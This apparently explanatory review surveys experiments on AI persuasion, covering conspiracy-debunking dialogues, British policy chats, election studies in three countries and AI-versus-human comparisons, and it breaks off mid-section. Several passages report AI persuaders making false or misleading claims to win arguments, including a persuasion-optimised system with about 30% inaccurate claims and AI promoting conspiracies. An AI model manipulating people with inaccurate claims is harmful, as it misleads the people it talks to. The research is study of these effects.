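# Why people update more readily when arguing with machines than with humans

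## What the comparison measures

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write replies to whatever a person types. Since about 2024, psychologists and political scientists have been instructing them to change people's minds in written conversation, and people do change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the most demanding comparison so far, compared AI systems with ordinary internet users, champion debaters and professional canvassers. The AI systems shifted opinions further than any of these groups did.

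Researchers disagree about the reason. The AI may argue better, or people may listen to a machine in a different spirit, and the loose statement that people "update more" with machines covers both possibilities. (To update is to revise a belief in response to something new. The word comes from probability theory, where the new thing is evidence; in a persuasion experiment it can be anything the other side says.)

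Psychologists long expected entrenched beliefs to resist argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) summarise the older view that people adopt conspiracy theories to meet needs for control, security or uniqueness, and protect them by motivated reasoning, which means judging unwelcome evidence more severely than welcome evidence. Psychologists had begun to grow less pessimistic before chatbots arrived. Nyhan (2021) argued in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* that corrections usually make people at least somewhat more accurate, and that later research and press coverage had exaggerated the "backfire effect", in which a correction strengthens the belief it targets.

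### A persuasion experiment, step by step

Most of the evidence comes from experiments with the same basic design, in which participants first rate a statement on a scale from 0 to 100. Hackenburg and colleagues used ten positions on British policy and averaged three such ratings. Costello and colleagues instead asked participants to describe a conspiracy theory they already believed, then rate it from 0 ("definitely false") through 50 ("uncertain") to 100 ("definitely true"). Researchers give most results in percentage points (pp), where one pp is one point on the scale.

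A computer then assigns each participant at random to a conversation. If participants chose their own partners, those who chose a chatbot might be younger, fonder of technology or less attached to their opinions, and any of those differences could be mistaken for an effect of the partner. The persuader, human or AI, has instructions to move the participant towards a given view. The two exchange typed messages for a few minutes; in Hackenburg and colleagues' policy studies, the median conversation lasted six turns and 14 minutes. The participant then rates the statement again.

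Two ratings from one group prove little. People rarely answer a repeated question in exactly the same way, and a group that researchers picked for its strong beliefs will tend to drift back towards the middle with no persuasion at all. A second group, also formed at random, therefore has a control conversation, a chat of similar form about some unrelated subject. The effect of persuasion is the difference between the two changes:

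effect = (after − before) in the persuasion group − (after − before) in the control group

If, to invent an example, average agreement goes from 40 to 53 among people who met a persuader and from 40 to 41 among people who chatted about gardening, the effect is 12 pp. To compare AI with human persuaders, researchers subtract one effect from the other. (In practice they fit a regression, which predicts the second rating from the first, the topic and the group. The result means the same thing and carries less noise.)

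The control conversation has a weakness because people who talked about gardening can't guess what the researchers are interested in, while people whom a chatbot has just pressed on immigration for ten minutes can, and may oblige them. Hackenburg and colleagues reply that part of the effect was still there months later, which politeness alone would hardly explain, though only a small part lasted that long. The problem mostly cancels out when an AI is compared with a human persuader, because both groups of participants have faced an attempt to persuade them.

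The size of an effect is easy to misread. An average of 10 pp could mean that everyone moved ten points, or that a tenth of the participants went from one end of the scale to the other. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likens ten points to entering a bar mildly against beer and leaving lukewarm about it. Percentages cause a separate confusion. The well-known figure from Costello and colleagues, a fall of about 20%, is a share of the participants' starting belief; on the 0–100 scale the same result was 12 to 17 pp. (The journal *Science* has since issued an expression of concern about that article because, as Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains, the authors had applied their screening criteria inconsistently.)

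### Three questions inside one

Suppose an AI beats a human persuader by 5 percentage points. The AI may have written better messages, whether in their facts, tone, length or speed of reply. The part of a belief change that comes from what the persuader said is the message effect. Or the participant may have given the same messages more credit after hearing that a machine wrote them. The part of a belief change that comes from who the participant thinks is speaking is the source effect. What researchers tell participants about their partner, true or false, is the label.

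Participants may also behave differently towards a machine. They may ask franker questions, concede a point without embarrassment, or do less counterarguing, which means producing reasons, aloud or in thought, against what one hears. This behaviour is hard to classify because either the label or the messages can cause it. Someone who believes no human is judging them may feel less need to win. But the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study also sent 294 words per reply after less than a second, while a debater sent 54 words after a minute and a half. A participant facing such a long reply may have less chance to find flaws in it, whoever sent it.

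An experiment's design determines which of these questions it can answer. Chang, Cai and Zhao (2025), in *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*, list the designs in use. Some researchers show messages by AI and by humans without naming the source, which tests the words. Some name the source truthfully, which tests the words and label together. Others present the same messages as AI's work to some participants and as human work to the rest. This isolates the label's effect, but *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that an experiment cannot estimate the actual source's effect if that source never varies.

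Participants who see no label still form opinions about who wrote a message. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 39% of the people who read an unlabelled message thought a human had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. AI is easier to recognise in live conversation, and participants in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* recognised an AI opponent about three times in four. Those who thought they had faced an AI also moved further towards their opponent's side. This could be a source effect, or people who had lost the argument may have decided afterwards that their opponent must have been a machine. To rule out this second explanation, researchers have to assign the label at random as well.

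### Splitting a difference in two

The cleanest design varies who wrote the message and who it is attributed to independently. Humans write some of the messages and AI writes the others, and each kind carries a human label half the time and an AI label the other half. The numbers in this table are invented, and each is an average effect compared with a control conversation.

| | Label: human | Label: AI |
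|---|---|---|
| A human wrote the words | 6 pp | 4 pp |
| AI wrote the words | 12 pp | 10 pp |

With truthful labels, the AI persuader scores 10 and the human persuader 6, a total difference of 4 pp in the AI's favour. The message effect is the 6 pp gained by replacing the human's text with the AI's under the same label (12 − 6 when labelled human, 10 − 4 when labelled AI). The source effect is the change from relabelling the same text from human to AI, which lowers the score by 2 pp whoever wrote it. The two effects add up to the total difference (6 − 2 = 4).

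Someone who ran only the truthful comparison would know the 4-point difference but could not work out the rest of the table. The difference would also be 4 if human and AI words were equally good and the AI label added four points by itself, so that both rows were 6 and 10. In that case, an AI that passes for human would lose its whole advantage, whereas in the table above it becomes more persuasive.

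Real effects may not always add up this way. If the bottom right corner were 13 instead of 10, AI's words would add 6 pp under a human label and 9 pp under an AI label, while the AI label would lower the result for human words by 2 pp and raise it for AI's words by 1 pp. Statisticians call this an interaction. The total, now 7 pp, can be correctly split as either 6 + 1 or 9 − 2, so there is no single message effect to report. Researchers usually average across the other factor, which gives 7.5 pp for the message and −0.5 pp for the source, but these averages can hide that the AI label helps AI's words and hurts human words.

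*AI can help people feel heard* (2024) tested a related question, whether a reply makes people feel heard, by showing both human and AI replies under both human and AI labels. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people rated AI's replies higher than human ones, but rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them. With truthful labels, people rated the two equally, so a study that used only truthful labels would have found no difference and missed both effects.

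Live persuasion is harder to fit into the table than a fixed text because the label can change the words. Participants who believe they are talking to a human may write longer or more personal messages, so the AI has different messages to answer. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) kept the AI's instructions the same under both labels, which is about as much as anyone can hold constant in a real exchange. A source effect from such a study includes any effect the label had on the conversation.

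### What a changed rating leaves open

We can't tell from the size of a belief change whether someone ended up nearer the truth. If one participant drops from 80 to 60 on a false conspiracy theory and a chatbot persuades another to go from 20 to 40, both have moved 20 percentage points, but only the first has become more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which AI led people to adopt conspiracy beliefs as well as to give them up. Most policy questions have no answer key, so researchers can only measure agreement. A move in the right direction can also be too large. Someone who goes from 50 to 90 because of a weak argument has reasoned badly, even if the conclusion is true.

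Participants are poor judges of whether a partner's claims are true. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no relation to participants' sense that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

When participants give a rating, they may be reporting a belief or an attitude. A belief is about what is true, for instance that a government agency killed a president. An attitude is a leaning for or against something, such as a tax or a party. Behaviour is what a person goes on to do, such as signing a petition, donating or voting. Most experiments record a stated belief or attitude minutes after the conversation ends, and any change may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI effect of 12.9 percentage points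 had shrunk to 1.9 points five to ten months later. Costello and colleagues found no detectable fading after two months, so durability may depend on the kind of belief as well as the time elapsed.

How much an AI changes people's attitudes may not predict how much it changes their behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI systems urge British adults to sign real petitions, and counted a signature only if the participant entered a name and an email address and agreed to receive updates. Conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that most increased stated support were not the ones that collected the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across fifteen versions and 0.18 across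 eight.

Correlations over so few points are imprecise and could hide a real link. A direct contrast in the same experiments is harder to dismiss. In the first study, telling the AI to supply information about the issue changed stated support nearly three times as much as other instructions did, but produced no more signatures. In the second, the same instruction ranked last of eight strategies at producing signatures. Attitudes also shifted mainly among participants who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who had. An explanation of why AI changes stated opinions may therefore not explain why it gets people to act.

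### Four explanations

There are four proposed explanations for AI's advantage. The simplest is that AI supplies more evidence, faster, than a person can type, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of its lead over the debaters to this. The second is that people trust machines to be neutral. Stanford's *AI rivals humans in political persuasion* (2025) describes participants who were more open to opposing views when they believed the arguments came from AI, which they saw as more objective. The third is social. Ballot and colleagues hypothesized that people counterargue less with a machine because they lose no standing by giving way to it. The fourth is that AI stays patient and courteous and answers the particular point a person has raised. Stafford notes in *Language models are persuasive* that civility and evidence topped the list of strategies in one analysis of AI persuaders.

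All four explanations could be partly true, but they predict different results when researchers tell participants that the machine is a human. Evidence and good manners are part of the message, so they should work about as well under the human label. Trust in a machine's neutrality depends on who participants think is writing, so it should disappear, along with most of the comfort of losing to a machine.

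## How far conversations with AI move conspiracy beliefs and political views

The best-known experiments on AI persuasion measure how much a conversation with an AI changes people's views, with no human persuader for comparison. Some are debunking dialogues, in which the AI argues against a false or unsupported belief that the participant has stated. The others are political experiments, in which it argues for a candidate or policy, usually where there is no correct answer.

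### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

Costello and colleagues began with the idea that corrections often fail because they are too general. Committed believers tend to know their subject, and two people who both think the CIA killed President Kennedy may have quite different reasons. A rebuttal written for the average believer therefore addresses points that the person reading it never relied on. A language model can reply to what a particular person has written.

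In January 2024 the researchers recruited Americans from an online survey panel, matched to the census for age, gender, race and ethnicity. Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and then the evidence that had led them to it. GPT-4 Turbo, the OpenAI model that would later argue with them, summarized the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence that the sentence was true. The analysis included only the roughly 72% who had described an actual conspiracy theory and leaned towards believing it.

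A random 60% of these believers then discussed their theory with the model for three rounds, which took 8.4 minutes on average. The model was given the theory and the participant's reasons and rating, and was instructed to "very effectively persuade" the person to drop the belief, in simple language. Its answers had no length limit and often ran to several hundred words, with headings and lists. The other 40% talked to the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether cats are better than dogs. In the pets conversation, the model was instructed to disagree. Those participants also argued with a machine, but the researchers detected no difference between how their conspiracy beliefs moved and how those of people who had chatted about firefighters did.

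All participants knew they were talking to an AI. Earlier studies gave some reason to expect this to make the AI less persuasive, since they had found people less receptive to corrections, advice and persuasion labeled as coming from an AI.

In the original article, belief started at an average of about 84 and fell by 16.8 percentage points more among people who had debated their theory than in the control group. Just over 27% of those who had debated ended below the midpoint of the scale, against 2.4% of the control group. A second experiment, in February and March 2024, addressed two possible problems with the first. Participants in the first had rated 15 famous conspiracy theories before naming their own, and the list might have suggested theories to them, so the second left it out. The researchers also blocked pasting, in case participants were having a chatbot write their answers. The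 effect in the second experiment was 12.3 percentage points.

*An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (Nieman Lab, 2024) includes a conversation in which the AI did unusually well. The participant believed that aliens had appeared at a Miami shopping mall and that the media had covered it up as a fight among teenagers. The participant cited a video of something that looked like an alien, and asked why else every police officer in the city would respond to a fight without weapons. The participant's confidence in the theory was 78.

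The model first called the question understandable. It wrote that police often send large forces to crowded places as a precaution, that a video can show a costume, a shadow or editing, and that a real visit from space would have drawn scientists from all over the world. The participant objected that a photograph showed a figure surrounded by police, yet nobody had been arrested, and asked why the place was so brightly lit. The model replied that police light up a scene so that they can see and stay safe, that they may have briefly held someone and let the person go, and that changing shifts can bring officers together by coincidence. The participant then agreed that it was perhaps "truly just an overblown altercation", and said goodbye "pretty amazed" at having changed their mind. The final rating was 12.

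The AI managed this with almost no evidence. It had no internet access, and nothing it wrote about that evening was specific to Miami. It gave reasons why a large police response and an odd video need not mean much, and that was apparently enough. The transcript is at least as consistent with the view that AI persuades by patiently answering the point a person has raised as with the view that it persuades by presenting many facts.

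*Why AI is better than humans at talking people out of…* (*Los Angeles Times*, 2024) describes a participant who thought Princess Diana had died so that Prince Charles could remarry. The AI told this participant that Charles's second wedding came eight years after her death. It told another, who doubted that Lee Harvey Oswald could have hit President Kennedy, that Oswald had been a sharpshooter in the Marines and had fired from about 90 yards. The researchers hired a professional fact-checker, who examined 128 of the AI's claims from conversations on eleven kinds of conspiracy theory and rated 127 true and one misleading.

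### How much the belief change amounts to

The evidence that the change lasted comes from the first experiment, in which researchers contacted participants again after ten days and two months. About a third had dropped out by the second follow-up, but those who stayed had started with similar beliefs to those who left. Participants in the debunking group also became slightly more sceptical of theories they had not discussed with the AI. Their belief in the famous theories fell by about 3 percentage points on average, while the control group's rose by 1.6 points.

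The effect held for politically charged subjects, such as fraud in the 2020 presidential election (10.6 pp) and COVID-19 (11.8 pp). It was weakest among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview. Their belief in the theory fell by 5.8 pp, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect for this group could be close to zero. Costello and colleagues add that people who take paid surveys may be easier to persuade than people who go to conspiracy meetings.

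Costello and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, which found that earlier attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs had an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. Their own two experiments found effects of 1.15 and 0.79. A standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread, and dividing by it allows comparisons between studies that used different scales. But this comparison overstates the AI's advantage. The sample contained only people who had rated their theory above 50, so their ratings were closer together than those of a mixed group, and the same change in points equaled more standard deviations. Much of the earlier work had also tested arguments on randomly chosen people, many of whom began with weak beliefs that could not fall much further.

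There is little evidence about behaviour. After the conversation, participants said they were more willing to unfollow accounts that promoted their theory and to argue with people who believed it, but their willingness to join a protest supporting it showed no statistically clear drop. The researchers also tried to record a real decision by having GPT-4 Turbo write a petition against each participant's theory, which the participant could choose whether to sign. Other people later read 404 of these petitions and judged that only about half opposed the theory, so the researchers discarded the measure. A person who thought the government was hiding aliens, for instance, got a petition demanding more government openness about aliens.

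Too few participants in the study believed in conspiracies that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra experiments with drugs on unwitting subjects, to show whether the AI would talk people out of them. Only 1.2% of participants in the second experiment, fewer than twenty people, named a true conspiracy, and the confidence interval for their change in belief ran from a fall of 39 percentage points to a rise of 52. Some of the optimism about the study still rested on the result that the AI did not reduce belief in true conspiracies, and David Rand, who co-wrote the study, told the *Los Angeles Times* that the model was "essentially following facts". Testing whether truth gives an AI persuader an advantage requires an experiment designed for the purpose. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reported one in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*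 and found no consistent sign of an advantage.

Robbie Sutton, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, was more pessimistic about the 2024 results. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that most participants kept their belief after a competent and respectful rebuttal, which suggests more resistance than open-mindedness. Nearly three quarters still leaned towards their theory at the end, and average belief remained above 60, The Decoder reports in *Tailored AI counter evidence can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, study finds*. Sutton and the researchers who ran the study interpret the same data differently. A fall of a fifth is large compared with a theory that facts should achieve nothing, but small given the quality of the evidence, because a person who took the AI's best arguments at face value ought often to have ended well below 50.

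Costello and colleagues also put their chatbot on a public website as DebunkBot. Dollman (2025), in *Debunkbot Analysis*, examined the ratings of visitors who finished a conversation and agreed to share their data. Of these, 61% ended less certain of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% ended more certain. The most common pair of ratings, at 9%, was 100 before and 100 after. The visitors were an unusual group: 68% identified with or leaned towards the Democrats, and more had a doctorate than had stopped at high school. Some were surely not sincere, as a few professed to believe that birds aren't real. The site also had no control group, so an unknown part of the 61% would have become less certain after a chat about an unrelated topic. These results make it harder to argue that the effect exists only among paid survey-takers, but they don't establish its size elsewhere.

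### The correction

*Science* published its expression of concern about the study in June 2026. According to the notice, which Phelan summarises, the analysis code did not consistently apply the screening criteria described in the article, and a programming error had added extra rows to the public dataset. Because of the extra rows, other researchers had struggled to reproduce some of the published numbers.

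Screening errors matter in an experiment like this because random assignment keeps two groups comparable only if later exclusions remove the same sort of people from both. If the code had dropped stubborn believers more often from the debunking group than from the control group, belief would have seemed to fall even if the conversations did nothing. The experiment was designed to exclude people before the conversation, which guards against this, but readers could not properly check that while the code and the article disagreed.

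The authors had reported the problems to the journal themselves, according to Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Costello said that no finding or conclusion would change. Better support comes from two independent experiments at Dartmouth College, whose results could not have come from a mistake in the original code. Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist whose work on corrections appeared earlier, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the original results in both experiments.

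A corrected version of *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* replaced the public files on 29 September 2026. With screening applied consistently, the first experiment has 748 people, down from the 774 reported in the article, and the second has 1,346. The primary analyses include the 2,044 of these 2,094 people who rated their belief both before and after the conversation. The article's abstract had reported 2,190 people. The average reduction in belief is still about 20% and still present after two months.

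The correction also clarifies that the answers about protests come only from the last wave of participants, because the earlier wording didn't specify which side the protest was on. The main results use ordinary standard errors, not the "robust" kind described in the article, which makes fewer assumptions. This choice can affect the width of a confidence interval but not the estimate. The percentage-point effects above come from the original article, and their decimals may change. The authors report that the corrected results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size. *Science* was checking this when it published its notice, and it does not appear to have issued a final correction by early December 2026.

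### Other beliefs, and events still unfolding

Several follow-up studies have tested whether the result depends on the particular conversations used in 2024. *Just the facts* tested eight versions of the debunking dialogue and found that the effect remained after most of the changes. Other studies have used the same dialogue on different beliefs.

Antisemitic conspiracy theories are a hard case because believers may care more about their hostility towards Jews than about the facts. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, published by the Anti-Defamation League, describes an experiment with 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. Participants were randomly assigned to a debunking conversation with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or to one of two control conditions. Belief fell substantially in the debunking group compared with the controls. Participants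 who began with an unfavourable view of Jews also came to view them more favourably.

The second result is more surprising, since the AI was told to debunk a theory, not to improve anyone's feelings. In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand described how it dealt with the claim that Jews control the media: it listed many large media companies not owned by Jews. Some prejudiced people apparently took such evidence seriously, which suggests that their prejudice depended partly on the claim, as well as making them more inclined to believe it.

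In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied the belief that fraud decided the 2020 American presidential election. Before the 2024 election, they ran two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed fraud claims. Each participant stated a claim, and the AI checked it and argued against it. One version of the AI used information, while the other also fitted its arguments to the participant's values. The two versions were about equally effective. The comparison conditions were a control conversation and a short message that only told participants their claim was incorrect. Both AI dialogues reduced confidence in the claim more than this message did, so the effect cannot come merely from learning that some authority disagrees.

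The strongest deniers in these experiments changed the most, but in the 2024 study, people who called their theory extremely important changed the least. The two findings can both be right, because a person can be quite certain that an election was stolen and seldom think about it. Strong believers also have more room to move down the scale than someone who starts at 55, who reaches "uncertain" after five points.

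All these beliefs concern events that journalists and investigators had written about for years before the AI was trained. A language model is trained on text collected up to some date and has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Bence Bago and Jean-François Bonnefon, who wrote the essay accompanying the 2024 study in *Science*, therefore doubted that the method would work on a brand-new theory.

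*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment that began in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024. The researchers recruited 789 American adults, and those with conspiratorial views about the attack had a five-turn conversation with an AI. The team first had to help the model find reliable reports. Costello told the *Los Angeles Times* that belief in conspiracy theories about the attack fell by 6 or 7 percentage points, about half the effect in the earlier experiments.

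The 2026 version of the paper also covers the killing of Charlie Kirk, a conservative activist whom a gunman shot at a university in Utah in September 2025. For this case the researchers gave the model a sheet of checked facts, each with its news source. The sheet listed the place, the date, the size of the crowd and what officials had disclosed about the suspect, and it stated that the authorities had given no details of the motive. The AI can use such a sheet to contradict an invented detail, but it can't offer an alternative to a rumour about something investigators haven't disclosed.

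The smaller effect for the Trump theories is weaker support than it seems for the view that evidence is what persuades people. The AI had less evidence about those theories, but the people, the theories and the length of the conversation also differed between the experiments. Somebody who forms a suspicion in the week of a shooting may hold it for different reasons than somebody who has believed in a Kennedy plot since school. Facts are also sometimes unnecessary, as in the Miami conversation, where belief fell by 66 pp although the AI had no information about the event.

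### Political opinions

An AI debunking a conspiracy theory has the evidence on its side, an advantage that political persuaders rarely have. Whether a country should raise a tax or admit more immigrants depends partly on what people value, and there are good arguments for more than one answer.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on such questions, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 stances on political issues. Hackenburg also led the later comparison with champion debaters. With so many participants, the researchers could change one feature of the AI at a time and estimate how much each affected its persuasiveness.

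GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people's views 41% further in a chat than with a single message of about 200 words, and the later GPT-4.5 moved them 52% further. The same model wrote both the message and its side of the chat, so the gain doesn't come from a more capable author. But the chats also took longer and contained more words, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the back-and-forth itself. About two fifths of the effect of conversation remained a month later. It faded much faster than the effect Costello and colleagues found with conspiracy theories.

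Using larger models and tailoring messages to each voter's personality and background mattered less than the researchers' other interventions, though many people had expected them to make AI persuasion dangerous. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 percentage points, and giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point.

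Larger gains came from post-training, which is what developers do to a model after its initial training on text. In one method, researchers took tens of thousands of earlier conversations, in which they knew how far each participant had moved, and used them to train a second model to predict which replies would persuade. In new conversations, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies for each turn, and the participant saw the one the second model rated most promising. Post-training methods like this raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The method brought a small, freely available model up to about the level of a much larger commercial system, so a campaign or government with a modest budget could use it.

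The instructions given to the model at the start of the conversation also affected persuasion, by up to 27%. Of the strategies the researchers took from the literature on persuasion, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to imitate deep canvassing, in which campaigners ask people about their experiences and listen without judging, worked less well than simply telling it to be persuasive. Across the versions of the AI, persuasion rose with claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation.

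The more persuasive versions were also less accurate. The researchers used an automated system to check 466,769 claims, and about four in five were broadly accurate. When they told GPT-4o to focus on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They then combined everything that had raised persuasion into a single system, which moved people by 15.9 percentage points on average and by 26.1 points among those who had initially opposed its position. About 30% of that system's claims were inaccurate.

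The experiments don't support the idea that the falsehoods did the persuading. A model explicitly told to use misleading information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A likelier explanation is that a model pushed to make many claims runs out of solid ones and turns to weaker ones, which participants believe nearly as much because they can't check them as they read. Either way, the first debunking study, in which 127 of 128 claims were true, is no guide to how accurate an AI will be in a political argument.

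### Voters in three countries

Opinions about a policy can be shallow, because many people have never thought about a particular rule on pensions or planning, and ten minutes of argument may be all they have ever heard about it. But political scientists have usually found it very difficult to change people's choice between two presidential candidates after months of campaigning.

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether conversations with AI change voters' views of candidates around three elections. They randomly assigned each participant to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates. The table shows how much the candidates' ratings shifted among people who had initially favoured the other side.

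| Election | Participants | Shift towards the AI's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 pp towards Harris, 1.5 pp towards Trump |
| Canada, federal, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 pp |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 pp |

The American experiment took place about two months before the vote. By then nearly everyone had a settled view of Donald Trump, who had been the Republican candidate twice before, and an AI could tell them little about him that was new. Canadian and Polish voters may have had more to learn about their candidates, which would explain the larger effects there, though the countries differ in many other ways. The same team also found large effects in Massachusetts, where voters were considering a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs.

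As in the British experiments, factual claims accounted for much of the persuasion. The models mostly used evidence about policies and records, and became far less persuasive when the researchers forbade them to use it. Some of the evidence was false, and in all three countries the AI made more inaccurate claims when it argued for the candidate of the right. Nobody had told it to do so, and the most likely source of the imbalance is the text the models learned from.

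Lin and colleagues compare their American result with political advertising. The shift of 3.9 percentage points towards Harris was roughly four times the effect that researchers had measured for video advertisements in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns, and the shift towards Trump was about one and a half times that effect. The comparison helps in judging whether the shifts are large, but an advertisement lasts perhaps half a minute and the viewer can look away. Participants in the experiment had agreed to several minutes of reading and replying, so advertisements may be at least as persuasive per minute of attention.

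### Why these results cannot rank machines above people

The study of conspiracy beliefs compared conversations with an AI about conspiracy theories to conversations with an AI about pets, firefighters or doctors. It had no human persuaders, so it didn't test the claim in the *Los Angeles Times* headline about it, that AI is better than humans at talking people out of conspiracy theories. The experiments on antisemitism, election denial, British policy and the three elections had no human persuaders either.

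When Nieman Lab asked Rand about this, he explained that nobody could find a human expert able to debunk every theory the participants might bring. Covering so many theories is a real advantage for the AI, but it doesn't show that the AI would do better on a single theory. A patient historian of spaceflight might do just as well in an eight-minute typed conversation with someone who doubted the moon landing. The pessimism about human debunkers comes largely from studies of fixed texts, which can't respond to objections, and from arguments with relatives, where few people have sources at hand and an instruction to stay polite.

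Comparisons with older figures can't show whether an AI persuades people better than a human would. The average effect of 0.16 standard deviations for earlier debunking and the small effects of television advertisements come from different people, in different years, who received a different amount of material in a different form. Any of these differences could explain the AI's larger effect, even if people respond to humans and machines in the same way. The first debunking study also can't show how participants responded to arguing with a machine in particular, since all of them knew they were doing so. To learn whether an AI moves people further than a person would, researchers have to randomly assign participants to talk with one or the other, in the same chat window and with the same task.

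## AI and human persuaders compared directly

Researchers were comparing machines with human persuaders before modern chatbots existed. Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI was about as persuasive as humans overall. AI was worse at changing what people said they intended to do, but no different in its effect on perceptions, attitudes and actual behaviour. However, the AI in these experiments took roles such as virtual assistant, "robot journalist" and AI doctor, and the article appeared only nine months after ChatGPT did, so few of the experiments can have tested a machine that could sustain an argument.

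Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, searched for experiments up to May 2025 that directly compared text by a language model with text by humans. Seven studies met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and twelve separate comparisons. On average, the models' text was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, which is close to no difference.

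However, the twelve results differed much more than chance would explain. Seven of the comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation, and five of those seven used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, OpenAI models from 2022 or earlier. When Hölbling and colleagues analysed model, format and subject together, AI did better relative to humans in conversation than in single messages. This analysis deserves little weight, because it ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4 and, as they warn, fitted many factors to few results.

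### Early conversations: roughly even

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, one of the seven studies, placed 900 Americans in ten-minute online debates between December 2023 and April 2024. They debated questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. A computer assigned each participant a side, regardless of their own view, and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

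Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate, and the researchers reported the results as odds (the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds of greater agreement with the opponent were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between humans. This means GPT-4 won about 181 comparisons for every 100 the human won, or 64.4% of those that were not tied. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9% higher, but the confidence interval ran from 16% lower to 77% higher, so it may have been no better than a human. Humans with the data did no better than humans without it.

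The original article concluded that GPT-4 owed its success to personal data. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that conclusion in *Author Correction* (September 2026) because of a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with the data and GPT-4 without it is not statistically significant (p = 0.07, not 0.04 as first reported). GPT-4 clearly beat the humans only when it had the data, but the experiment was too small to establish that the two versions differed from each other. The much larger British experiments, in which personal information added less than one percentage point, suggest that the data probably mattered little.

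Two features of the debates make the AI's performance harder to judge. GPT-4 was told to write only one or two sentences at each stage, so the human debaters wrote more. Participants also had to argue for an assigned side, and in every condition except the one where GPT-4 had personal data about them, they tended to finish more firmly on that side than they began. Someone who spends ten minutes defending school uniforms may well come to like them, and the opponent's arguments had to overcome that effect first.

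Havin and Kleinman (2025), in *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, let people talk more freely. Their main experiment was in Hebrew, had 200 participants and covered five Israeli policy questions, such as whether to tax foods high in saturated fat. Half chatted with a partner on Telegram, a messaging app, and half read paragraphs a partner had written. After chatting, people changed 19.2% of their yes-or-no answers if the partner was GPT-4 and 23.6% if it was a human. After reading, they changed 18.4% and 21.2%, respectively.

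The statistical tests favoured no difference, though with 50 people in each group they could have missed a modest one. The exchanges were also more like discussions than contests. The human partners only had to cover all five topics, whereas the AI was told to be assertive. The AI also shortened each message and rewrote it in the participant's style before sending it. Since participants knew in advance whether they would talk to a human or a bot, the result combines the effect of the messages with the effect of knowing who or what sent them.

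### Paying the humans to win

An AI might persuade better than ordinary survey participants only because the humans don't try very hard. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, therefore paid human persuaders for succeeding. Quiz takers answered ten questions, which included trivia, optical illusions and forecasts, and earned money for correct answers. Most of them chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or one of the paid humans. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI, and that its advice might not be helpful.

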